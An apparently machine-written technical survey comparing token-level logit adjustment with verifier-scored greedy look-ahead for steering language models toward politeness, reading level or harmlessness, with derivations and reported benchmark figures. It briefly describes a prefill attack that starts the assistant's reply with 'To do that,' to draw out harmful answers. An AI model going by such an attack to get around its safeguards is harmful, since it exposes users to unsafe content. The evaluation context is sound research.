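# Steering language models by scoring short continuations with a verifier, compared with adjusting one token at a time

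## How a model chooses tokens, and what it means to steer it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Steering it means changing its output as it writes, without retraining it, so that the text has a desired property, such as a polite tone, a given topic, or no toxic language. Methods that steer by intervening in the choice of each next piece fall into two broad families. One directly changes the scores of the candidate pieces. The other writes a short continuation after each candidate, has a separate program score the results, and uses those scores to choose among the candidates. Both approximate the same calculation, which is easy to write down but infeasible to carry out in full for a realistic model.

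### From scores to text

Tokens are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" is a likely next token and "of" is an unlikely one. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*, a toy vocabulary of four words has logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model picks one token, adds it to the text, and computes new logits for the next position.

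Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. It optimises each step separately, so it doesn't necessarily find the most probable text, and the text it produces is itself improbable. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives an example in which the leading token has probability 0.45 at every step, so a run of seven leading tokens has probability 0.45^7, or about 0.0037. Sampling instead draws a token at random, according to the probabilities. If the long tail of implausible tokens holds 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one of them, and everything afterwards builds on that token. Top-k sampling therefore keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. Many steering methods use the same k tokens as their candidate set.

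### Steering beside its alternatives

Steering at the choice of tokens is one of several ways to control the concept, meaning the property that should be brought into a text or kept out of it. Prompting, which asks for the property in the instructions, is still the dominant approach according to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026). It takes little effort, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Beyond Tokens*, warn that slight changes of wording can shift the results considerably. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on suitable examples, gives strong and stable control, but An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, object that it needs labelled data and computation and that the result is tied to one trained model. Activation editing changes the network's internal values during a run, typically by adding a fixed vector to them. Heyman and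 Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, report that this often does worse than prompting, although their own variant compares favourably with prompting on the benchmark AxBench. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that activation editing matched or beat prompting for the coarsest kind of control but did much worse on more specific requests. Steering at the choice of tokens needs only the logits and some way of scoring text, so a user can change the concept without changing the network. It is less clear whether it beats a good prompt. On a reading-level task, An and colleagues reached 84.5% accuracy by adjusting logits, against 37.1% by prompting, but they used base models with no training in following instructions, which makes this a weak test of prompting.

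### Concepts a program can check, and concepts it cannot

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, divide concepts into two kinds. A lexical concept is a rule about tokens, such as requiring a certain word or forbidding a certain phrase. A semantic concept concerns tone or meaning. Their example is "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky although no single word in it is. A short program can check a lexical concept, but checking a semantic one requires a learned model, usually a neural classifier trained on labelled texts. In either case, the program or model that scores a text for the concept is called the verifier.

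A rule that is easy to check can still be hard to steer by. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), an early paper on predicting how unfinished text will turn out, calls a rule "prefix-checkable" if a model can guarantee that it satisfies the rule by never choosing a word that immediately breaks it. A ban on a word is prefix-checkable, but a requirement that a word appear somewhere is not, because no token violates it until the text ends. A program that checks the finished text in microseconds therefore can't guide the choice of the fifth token. Rhyme is similar. In one of the paper's poetry experiments, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have made sense but come too early, so the steered model wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Politeness and topic are harder still, since a rude opening may turn out to be a quotation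 that the next sentence condemns.

### The exact rule

Steering must do more than make a model's text satisfy a concept such as politeness, because a model that always writes the same polite sentence does that perfectly. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) adds a second requirement, that the steered model should differ as little as possible from the original. The paper measures this difference by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a verifier that answers yes or no, one distribution meets both requirements best. It removes every text that fails and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor, which is the same as conditioning the original model on the concept. Most learned verifiers instead return a probability between 0 and 1. A text that scores 0.3 then keeps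 30% of its weight before the rescaling, so even perfect steering lets some borderline texts through.

This target concerns finished texts, and a model chooses tokens, so the target has to become a rule for one step. Write x for the text so far, v for a candidate token, y for everything that might follow it, p for the model's probabilities and φ for the verifier's score of the finished text. The target gives each finished text the weight p × φ. The total weight behind candidate v is the sum of these weights over all finished texts that begin with x and then v:

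Σ p(v | x) · p(y | xv) · φ(xvy), summed over all continuations y.

The first factor is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum. What remains is

E(xv) = Σ p(y | xv) · φ(xvy),

the average score of the finished text over all the continuations the model might write, each counted by its probability. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, call this the expected attribute probability. Dividing by the total for all candidates gives the rule:

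p(v | x, concept) = p(v | x) · E(xv) / E(x).

A token's new probability is its old probability times the expected attribute probability after the token is added, divided by E(x), the expected attribute probability before the token is chosen. E(x) is the same for every candidate token.

For the same four words, suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the continuations after "all" would have the wanted property, 50% of those after "the", 90% after "your" and 60% after "that". Multiplying each word's original probability by its percentage gives 0.088, 0.165, 0.135 and 0.048, which sum to 0.436. Dividing each product by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.20, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.11. "All" drops from first place to third. "Your" roughly doubles its probability but still ranks below "the", because the model originally gave it a lower probability.

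Working one step at a time introduces no error of its own. When the steps are multiplied together, the E at the top of each fraction cancels the E at the bottom of the next, so the product for a whole text is p × φ divided by a single constant, which is exactly the target. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) state more generally that token-by-token steering is exact if the score of each unfinished text equals the expected score of its completions. Any departure from the target therefore comes from errors in E or from cutting down the candidate set.

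Steering away from a concept means replacing φ with 1 − φ, and therefore E with 1 − E. When the concept is rare, steering toward it changes the model much more than steering away from it. Suppose that 5% of continuations after one token are toxic, and 2% after another. Steering toward toxicity multiplies the odds of the first token relative to the second by 2.5, while steering away lowers them by about 3%. With a yes-or-no verifier, the KL divergence from the original model is the negative natural logarithm of the share of the original model's texts that pass, a relation that Kim and colleagues use in their analysis. If a concept occurs in 2% of texts, excluding it gives a divergence of about 0.02, and requiring it in every text gives about 3.9.

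Even with a simple ban, the rule for choosing a token has to account for what is likely to follow it. Kim and colleagues consider a model that must never write the token "bad". Deleting "bad" from the candidates at each step and rescaling the remaining probabilities enforces the ban but produces the wrong distribution. Suppose the model begins with A or B equally often, and the next token is "bad" 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Of the texts that avoid "bad" without intervention, 90% begin with B. Deleting "bad" at each step still leaves half of all texts beginning with A, even though the original model seldom continues A acceptably.

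### Why nobody can compute it

A model can sample from the exact target by writing complete texts until one passes the verifier. Loula and colleagues note that the expected number of attempts is one divided by the share of texts that pass. This is practical for a property found in half of all texts, but when only one text in a thousand has the property, it takes an average of a thousand complete drafts to get each text kept.

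Computing E directly is harder, because the number of possible continuations is the vocabulary size raised to the power of their length. Aboulalaâ puts vocabularies at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens. Most have negligible probability, but there is no general way to tell in advance which ones matter.

A sum of that size can sometimes be computed efficiently, but a simple concept does not generally make this possible. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) gives the requirement that a sentence end with the word "dog" as an example of an intractable condition. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves a result of this kind for the condition that a text have a fixed length. It constructs an artificial model whose first m tokens are random zeros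 and ones, read as true or false values for the m variables of a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the text ends there; otherwise, the model writes one more token before ending. The probability that the text stops after m tokens is then the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. An efficient method for computing such probabilities could therefore be used to count the solutions of any logical formula, a problem for which no efficient algorithm is known.

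This is a worst-case result, and no one trains language models to hide logic puzzles. It also concerns exact values, and a rough estimate might be enough. It does rule out a general shortcut, and more training does not provide one either. Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and some efficiently checkable rules, no efficient token-by-token model reproduces the conditioned distribution. Their proof relies on the standard assumption that P and NP differ (that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly).

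A neural verifier adds to the difficulty because its score is not a product of separate weights, one for each token. If it were, part of the sum could be worked out in advance and reused. Ahmed and colleagues observe that there is no known efficient way to update a text's score after adding a token by processing only that token. Even if the verifier's score did factor by token, the language model would also need a compact memory, so that many different openings could share one calculation. Pachet and Roy point out that this works for finite-state Markov models, which condition each token on a limited summary of what came before. A modern language model can condition on every detail of a long context, and much of its quality comes from doing so.

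### One quantity, many estimates

The remaining step is to estimate E, the verifier's average score over possible continuations, and methods that otherwise look unrelated can be compared by how they do this. One-token adjustment replaces the average with a score for the token itself, or for the text up to and including it. Some versions train a prefix scorer, a model that predicts from unfinished text how the finished text will score. Greedy look-ahead writes one continuation, taking the most probable token each time, and uses the verifier's score of that text. Other methods average over several sampled continuations, or replace the language model with a simpler one for which the sum over all continuations can be computed.

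Weng and colleagues object that trained predictors of E need a great deal of data for each new concept, and that sampled futures give noisy estimates when the concept is rare. If one continuation in a hundred has the property, ten independent samples miss it about 90% of the time, giving an estimate of zero for a token that should score above zero. More samples would help, but a method has to estimate E again for each candidate at each step. With 20 candidates and a text of 100 tokens, that is 2,000 estimates, so even one short continuation per candidate multiplies the computation many times over.

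## One-token adjustment: changing the scores of the next token

One-token adjustment avoids writing continuations altogether. It replaces E, the expected attribute probability, with a score that a lookup table or a small auxiliary model can supply for each candidate at once. Multiplying a token's probability by a factor is the same as adding the factor's logarithm to its logit, so most of these methods share one form:

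new logit of v = old logit of v + strength × score of v

Softmax then turns the new logits into probabilities. The exact rule is the case where the score is log E and the strength is 1. In practice, methods take the score from a fixed table, a comparison between language models, or a model trained to predict how unfinished text will turn out.

### A fixed table of token scores

The simplest score depends on the token and nothing else. SWAI, the method that An and colleagues propose, builds its table by counting tokens in texts that already carry class labels, such as news articles rewritten at elementary, intermediate and advanced reading levels. For a target class, each token v gets the score

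z(v) = (log-odds of v in the target class − log-odds of v in the other classes) / standard error,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the token's frequency divided by the frequency of all other tokens. Dividing by the standard error keeps a token that occurred twice, both times in elementary articles, from outranking one that occurred a thousand times and mostly in them.

While the model writes, SWAI takes the 100 most probable next tokens, ranks them by z, and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top 50. All 50 get the same bonus, regardless of score. The bonus multiplies the odds of a favoured token against an unfavoured one by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

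The four candidates after "So long and thanks for" had probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If these are the only candidates, the target is politeness, and "your" and "the" have the two highest scores, the bonus raises "the" to 0.55 and "your" to 0.25, and lowers "all" to 0.17 and "that" to 0.03. "Your" is in fact among the 50 highest-scoring polite tokens in the table that An and colleagues built from online requests, and it would have the same score even in "this is your fault".

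The bonus from such a table probably affects sentence length as well as vocabulary. For elementary articles, the full stop has the second-highest score, just behind "people", while the comma and "which" rank high for advanced articles. The toxicity table is more worrying, because using it to steer away from toxicity also steers toward the prose of news reports and away from words for groups that are often the targets of abuse. Its highest-scoring toxic token is "you", ahead of every swear word, and the top 50 also include "black", "woman" and "women". The top non-toxic tokens include "the", "government", "million" and "percent".

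An and colleagues checked that the effect comes from the table's specific scores, not just from disturbing the model's output. When they shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they asked for elementary text but used the table for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78% of the elementary texts, 63% of the intermediate ones and 73% of the advanced ones. These figures are lower than the 84.5% overall from the AI judge, GPT-4o, but the human sample may have been small, since the individual annotators' percentages are consistent with as few as 17 texts per level.

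### Contrasting two models

A score that depends on context has to come from a model that reads the context. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a language model trained to write text of whatever class a label at the start specifies. At each step they ran it twice on the same text, once with the wanted label c and once with the opposite label c̄. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class:

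P(c | xv) = P(xv | c) / (P(xv | c) + P(xv | c̄))

GeDi raises this class probability to a power ω greater than 1 and multiplies the original probability of v by the result. It also adjusts for text length and discards some of the tokens with the lowest class probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is equally likely under both labels. "Your" has a probability of 0.27 under the wanted label and 0.03 under the other, so its class probability is 0.27/0.30, or 90%. "All" has 0.10 and 0.40, which gives 20%. A word that both labels make equally likely gets 50%, however common it is. This matters because the labelled texts usually come from a narrow source. Krause and colleagues trained one of their models on film reviews, and by itself it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. But words such as "cinematic" are likely under both labels, so the contrast removes most of that bias and leaves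 the difference in sentiment.

Scoring the whole vocabulary takes two runs of the auxiliary model, whereas an ordinary classifier needs a separate run for each candidate token. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 seconds for the same model without steering. PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal values, took 3.1 seconds.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the labels with two separately trained models: an "expert" trained on text with the wanted property and an "anti-expert" trained on text without it. With z for the original logits and z⁺ and z⁻ for those of the expert and the anti-expert, the rule is

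new logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻).

Their example is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", which could continue with "her" or "his". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "her" has a probability of 0.2 under the expert and 0.4 under the anti-expert, while "his" has 0.4 under the expert and 0.2 under the anti-expert. At the paper's strength for toxicity, α = 2, each word's weight is multiplied by the square of its expert-to-anti-expert ratio. The weight of "her" falls to a quarter and that of "his" rises fourfold, so the odds of "his" against "her" rise by a factor of 16. Neither word is toxic, but the anti-expert gives "her" more weight because that word is more likely at such a point in the toxic comments it learned from, partly because of what comes after it. A comparison of next-token probabilities can therefore carry some information about the text that follows.

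DExperts picks the candidates from the original model's distribution before it applies the contrast, so the auxiliary models can't bring back a token to which the original model gives too low a probability. Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 harmless prompts, sampling 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Unsteered GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. GeDi reduced this to 22% and DExperts to 13%. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency where lower is better, was 25 for unsteered text, 60 with GeDi and 32 with DExperts. The smallest experts did as well as the largest on toxicity, and training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi.

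Both methods now serve as baselines. An and colleagues report that SWAI beat them on reading level, politeness and toxicity without any auxiliary model. This is a little surprising, because SWAI's table doesn't take context into account and the baselines' models do. Reading level, at least, suits a table, since it depends largely on word frequency and sentence length.

### Prefix scorers: one token changed, the whole text predicted

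FUDGE, the method of Yang and Klein, makes the plainest use of a prefix scorer. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the scorer's prediction and rescales:

new p(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) · B(xv),

where B is the predicted chance that the finished text will have the property. This is the exact rule with B in the place of E, except that FUDGE considers only the 200 most probable tokens, to save time.

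The predictor is trained on the openings of labeled texts. A formal text of 30 tokens supplies 30 training examples: the first token with the label "formal", the first two tokens with the same label, and so on up to the whole text. If 30% of the texts with a certain opening are formal, the best single prediction for that opening is 0.3. The predictor thus learns an average over many possible continuations during training, so it doesn't have to generate any during steering. In the paper's example of one step toward formality, the candidates for the third token include "want" and "prefer". The predictor estimates how likely each three-token opening is to become a formal sentence, the program multiplies these estimates by the language model's probabilities and rescales the results, and the model samples "prefer". If the predictor gave the earlier values of 20%, 50%, 90% and 60% for the four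 words after "So long and thanks for", the result would match that of the exact rule.

When Yang and Klein steered a model toward the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of words that defined the topic, but the phrase led easily to "Earth", which was. A method that rewards topic words only as they appear would not have raised the score of "ship". "One-token" therefore describes only how much a method changes at each step, and its scores can still take later tokens into account.

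In Yang and Klein's poetry test, the model had to write the second line of a couplet in the right metre, with a rhyme and the end of a sentence on the tenth syllable. They trained a predictor for each of the three requirements on 10 million texts written by GPT-2 Medium, the model they wanted to steer, and added the predictors' log-probabilities to its logits. The steered model met all the requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version and 0% for the unsteered model. Perplexity rose from 44 to 71, although Shakespeare's own lines scored 334.

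Training on the model's own writing matters because E is an average over the continuations this model would write. A predictor trained on human comments learns how human comments turn out, which may differ from how the model's continuations turn out. Prefix scorers can also be wrong about short openings, whatever they were trained on.

The scorer has to process every candidate at every step, and *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduces the computation this takes. Its scorer is a small language model in which the internal values for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. Adding a candidate leaves the earlier values unchanged, so the program can store them and compute only those for the new token. For 20 candidates at each of 20 steps, the scorer processes 400 tokens, compared with 4,200 if it reread the whole text each time. In general, for k candidates and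 m tokens, the work grows with km instead of km², but storing the values takes extra memory.

Like FUDGE, their scorer learns from every prefix of the labelled texts, but longer prefixes count for more in training, in proportion to their length. In a 20-token text, the full text has 20 times the weight of the first token. The steering rule is

new logits = z + βρ,

where ρ is the predicted reward, between 0 and 1, and β is the strength. FUDGE adds the logarithm of its prediction, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles a token's weight, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only an eighth. Reward-Augmented Decoding gives both the same effect. With the same four predictions and β = 10, the probability of "your" jumps from 0.15 to 0.93.

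Deng and Raffel calculated that, with 20 candidates and a scorer of 124 million parameters, steering takes 3.4 times as many arithmetic operations as running GPT-2 Large unsteered, but only 1.03 times as many for the much larger LLaMA 65B. The method worked less well on LLaMA. At β = 100, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 0.5% for GPT-2 Large and 8.1% for LLaMA 65B, down from 21.5% unsteered. They suspect this is because LLaMA divides text into tokens differently from the GPT-2 scorer, which may make the scores less accurate, and they recommend using a scorer from the same family as the model.

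The evidence that Reward-Augmented Decoding is less toxic than older methods at high strengths is stronger than the evidence that it is more fluent. Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' outputs with the 2023 version of the same toxicity classifier, and the measured share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 22% to 5.5% for GeDi and from 13% to 2.1% for DExperts. But they took most of the baseline perplexities from earlier papers, and these don't all match. Unsteered GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 11.3 in their table and 25 in Liu and colleagues' table, while the values for GeDi and DExperts are the same in both.

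### What the strength setting does

At a strength of zero, the model writes as it would unsteered. In the limit of infinite strength, the method always picks the candidate with the best score, and the model's own probabilities only determine which tokens are candidates. The exact rule lies between these extremes, and many methods deliberately use a higher strength. Cubing the four predictions before multiplying, as GeDi would with ω = 3, raises the probability of "your" from 0.31 to 0.64. Yang and Klein point out that they could strengthen FUDGE by scaling its predictions, but they chose not to because the result would no longer be the original model conditioned on the concept.

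A stronger adjustment often gives more control. On GPT-2 Large with 20 candidates, raising β from 10 to 300 reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 7.6% to 0.1%, but raised perplexity from 12.5 to 20. Most of this reduction came by β = 100, where the share was 0.5% and perplexity was 13.7.

With SWAI, raising the bonus too far weakens control itself. Accuracy on reading level rose from 65% with a bonus of 1.0 to 85% with 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and again at 2.5. An and colleagues explain that a large bonus overrides the context and favours tokens that are characteristic of the level but less plausible, so the text loses the coherence a judge needs to recognise its level.

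Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, give a fuller sweep for a classifier. They wanted responses that suit individual users, and inferred from each user's past ratings how much that person minded six kinds of toxic language. At each step a toxicity classifier scores the text with each candidate added, and the method subtracts a penalty:

new logit of v = old logit of v − α · Σ (user's sensitivity × toxicity score), summed over the six kinds.

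It then takes the candidate with the highest result. The measure of control is how much closer the response comes, in its six toxicity scores, to the one that the user had rated highest. On 200 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Strength α | Reduction in distance from the preferred response | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.3% | 2.4 |
| 2,500 | 25.3% | 2.4 |
| 5,000 | 27.8% | 2.4 |
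| 7,500 | 28.2% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 33.6% | 2.6 |
| 15,000 | 26.8% | 7.5 |
| 20,000 | 31.4% | 7.7 |
| 30,000 | 30.9% | 11.7 |

The strengths look enormous because the method multiplies two fractions that are usually small. As the strength increases to 10,000, control improves and perplexity rises only a little. Beyond that, perplexity more than quadruples and control stops improving. The exact peak is unreliable because the table comes from a single random seed, and in the main test the reduction at α = 10,000 had a standard deviation of 8.5 points over three seeds. The plateau is more credible because, at such strengths, tiny differences in the classifier's score outweigh large differences in plausibility, and many of those tiny differences are probably noise when the sentence is unfinished.

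Steering too weakly can also fail. The same study built an expert and an anti-expert by giving one model different instructions, and with α at 0.25 the responses were 25% further from the target than unsteered ones. The best result, a 47% reduction, came from a prompt with safety instructions and examples. But that prompt mostly made the text safer for everyone, and it was among the worst of the seven methods at reducing the specific kinds of toxicity each user minded.

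### Intervening only when the text is at risk

Reweighting also changes responses that were already acceptable. Even a gentle setting shifts the odds at every step, and over a few hundred tokens the model will almost certainly write something different. Value-filtered decoding, from Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replaces the reweighting with a threshold. It uses a prefix scorer that predicts the chance V that the finished response will be safe. A candidate whose V is below a threshold c is excluded, and the others keep their original odds against one another:

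new p(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) if V(xv) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example with four predicted tokens, setting c = 0.3 removes only "all" and changes the probabilities of "the", "your" and "that" to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14. Setting c = 0.1 changes nothing. The renormalized distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of all distributions that give zero probability to tokens below the threshold.

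If V is accurate, the threshold also limits how many safe responses the filter disturbs. Let p be the share of the model's responses to a prompt that are safe, and consider the responses in which V at some point falls below c. At that moment the chance of a safe ending is less than c, so among these responses the safe ones number at most c/(1 − c) times the unsafe ones. The unsafe ones can't exceed 1 − p of all responses. The share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is therefore at most

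c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

If 90% of responses are safe, a threshold of 0.3 disturbs at most 4.8% of them, and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11%.

A real scorer only estimates V, so this argument no longer holds. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold c from data. They took safe responses from a held-out set of 1,000, recorded the lowest estimate each one reached, and chose c so that the filter would disturb no more than a permitted share α of them. This guarantee holds even for a poor scorer, as long as new prompts resemble the held-out ones, but a poor scorer requires a low threshold, so the filter catches fewer unsafe responses.

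Their scorer is a small network that reads the model's internal values, so the method needs more access to the model than SWAI or DExperts does. They trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 of the model's own responses to each. As it writes, the program draws a token and keeps it if it passes. If it fails, the program draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it keeps the one with the highest estimate.

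On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations for testing helpfulness and harmlessness, 84% of the unsteered responses were harmless. With the filter, the results were:

| Permitted share α of safe responses disturbed | All responses left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 94% | 45% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96% | 43% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96% | 42% |

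With the strictest limit on unnecessary changes, the filter gave no visible gain in safety, with a standard error of about 3 points. It still changed 17% of all responses. The limit allows only about 4 of those 17 points to come from safe responses, so the filter probably altered most of the unsafe ones without making them safe. It can also turn a safe response into an unsafe one, as it did in three of the six examples in the paper. In one of them, the original response steered away from Molotov cocktails, while the filtered one began to describe what they are made of. To get a clear improvement in safety, a user has to accept changes to many responses that were fine. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because the judge counted refusing a harmful request as unhelpful.

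Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with three methods that use the same scorer in other ways, including Controlled Decoding, which multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV). All three methods changed every response. At similar levels of safety, the filter's responses stayed much closer to the original model's. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or better on two of the three datasets, but had no advantage on the third.

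The threshold should also make the method less sensitive to errors in V, since an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. This advantage can disappear if many candidates lie close to the threshold. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates, the filter produced more harmless responses than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But they ran Controlled Decoding at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five settings they had tried. With V between 0 and 1, that setting can raise the odds of one token over another by at most 22%, so the test is better evidence that the filter withstands noise than that it outperforms a strong competitor. The model that judged the responses had also supplied the scorer's training labels, so comparisons with unsteered text probably favour every method that uses this scorer.

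## Greedy look-ahead: scoring a short continuation of each candidate

A prefix scorer needs training for every new concept. Look-ahead avoids this by generating a continuation instead of relying on the scorer's prediction, so a verifier built for ordinary text, such as an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier, can do the scoring. The greedy version generates only one continuation per candidate and uses the score of that text as an estimate of E, the average over all continuations.

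### The algorithm

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, describe the usual procedure. To choose a single token, a program goes through five steps:

1. It takes the k most probable next tokens as the candidate set.
2. After each candidate, the model writes d more tokens, always the most probable ones.
3. The verifier scores each of the k extended texts.
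4. The program keeps the candidate whose text has the highest score.
5. It discards all the continuations, including the best one, and returns to step 1 with the text one token longer.

With 10 candidates and a horizon of 32 tokens, the model writes 320 extra tokens for each one it keeps, so the method is slow. Step 5 discards everything after the first token of each continuation because the verifier has influenced only that token. The program can then steer the next token too, and look ahead one token further.

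Some versions change step 4 so that the model's own probabilities count as well. The exact rule does this by multiplying each candidate's probability by its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has written "The new neighbour is a" and should avoid insults. The verifier scores harmlessness from 0 to 1, either as soon as the candidate is in place or after greedy look-ahead:

| Candidate | Original probability | Score at once | Resulting probability | Score after look-ahead | Resulting probability |
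|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| friendly | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| real | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

"The new neighbour is a complete" contains no insult, so scoring it without a continuation changes almost nothing. But the model's most probable continuation is "idiot", and adding that word lowers the score to 0.05. The three products of probability and score are then 0.025, 0.294 and 0.190. Dividing them by their sum, 0.509, gives the last column.

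Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, made the same comparison on summaries of news articles. They steered for faithfulness, meaning that a summary states only what the article supports. Both methods considered the 5 most probable tokens at each step and used the same verifier. One scored the unfinished summary, and the other scored the summary after the model had greedily written the rest of it. On the XSum dataset, a separate error detector flagged 65.4% of unsteered summaries, 64.1% when the verifier scored unfinished text, and 60.5% with look-ahead. On the CNN/DM dataset, the figures were 8.2%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Looking ahead therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain on XSum and all of it on CNN/DM. However, this verifier was designed for complete summaries, so the result is weak evidence about prefix scorers,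 which learn from unfinished text.

Nakshatri and colleagues measured larger effects on two other tasks. In one, the model had to write a sentence containing every word on a short list. In the other, it had to reply harmlessly to people who were trying to provoke harmful answers. The comparison is with the same model writing greedily:

| Model | All words used, unsteered | All words used, look-ahead | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, look-ahead |
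|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 60.8% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 91.8% |
| Bloomz-7.1B | 88.3% | 96.4% | 72.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 85.7% | 96.2% | 91.8% | 97.2% |

On both tasks, the models that did worse without steering gained more from it. The harmlessness figures are fairly trustworthy evidence of control, because the classifier that judged the replies was not the one used for steering, and the test covered 2,000 conversations. All three models are small and old by current standards.

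### From required words to any verifier

Early look-ahead had no concept to steer toward. Wang, Kuo and Katz (2020), in *Investigating the Decoders of Maximum Likelihood Sequence Models*, used it to find more probable translations, choosing whichever word began the most probable continuation up to five tokens long. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding*, turned it into a way of controlling content. The name refers to A\*, a classic route-finding algorithm that ranks each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Their method ranks partial sentences in a similar way:

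score = log-probability of the text so far + estimate of what the continuation will add.

The concept is a set of words or phrases that the text must contain or avoid. In the paper's example, "snow" still has to appear. "Summer" is the more probable next word, but the program chooses "winter" because it makes "snow" more probable later on. The program looks up the model's probability for the missing word at each position along the greedy continuation, and uses the logarithm of the highest one as the estimate. A candidate that raises the probability of "snow" from 1% to 10% therefore scores higher even if the continuation doesn't contain the word, whereas checking only for the word would not detect the difference.

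NeuroLogic, the earlier method on which Lu and colleagues built, had no look-ahead and gave credit only for required phrases that were already complete or partly written. Adding greedy look-ahead improved control most when GPT-2, without task-specific training, wrote questions containing given keywords. The share of keywords used rose from 91% to 100%, and human judges' overall rating rose from 2.51 to 2.76 on a three-point scale. With a GPT-2 fine-tuned to write sentences from word lists, coverage was already 97.7% and barely changed, but the rating still rose from 2.50 to 2.59. Estimating where a required word could come later lets the model delay the word until it fits naturally. For the words "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", NeuroLogic wrote "Piece of wood used for cutting." With look-ahead, it wrote "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw."

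Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, kept the same form of score but allowed any verifier to supply the second part:

score of v = log p(v | x) + λ · h(x, v and the continuation),

where h is the verifier's score and λ sets its strength. (They use the log-probability of the whole text up to v, but the part before v is the same for every candidate.) Their case for look-ahead is that many verifiers can't sensibly judge half a reply.

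To test this on harmlessness, they trained small reward models, which score replies, on human preferences, and used them to steer MPT-7B-instruct. On a set of harmful questions, 43% of the unsteered replies were harmless. A safety prompt raised this to 63%, and look-ahead with a reward model for harmlessness raised it to 100%. But on ordinary requests, only 23% of replies were helpful with that reward model, compared with 33% unsteered and 60% with the safety prompt. A reward model trained on both qualities kept harmlessness at 100% and raised helpfulness to 67%. Look-ahead also held up better than the safety prompt against a simple attack that put the words "To do that," at the start of the assistant's reply, with 73% of replies harmless compared with 20%.

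These differences are large, but the main results could all have come from as few as 30 replies per test, so a gap of 5 or 10 points means little. The same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' comparison of look-ahead with fine-tuning on the same reward model, which they ran on a smaller model. Fine-tuning gave 80% harmless and 70% helpful replies, look-ahead gave 83% and 53%, and the two together gave 93% and 70%. Look-ahead may prevent harm about as well as fine-tuning, but it is harder to argue that it is as helpful.

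### When one continuation misleads

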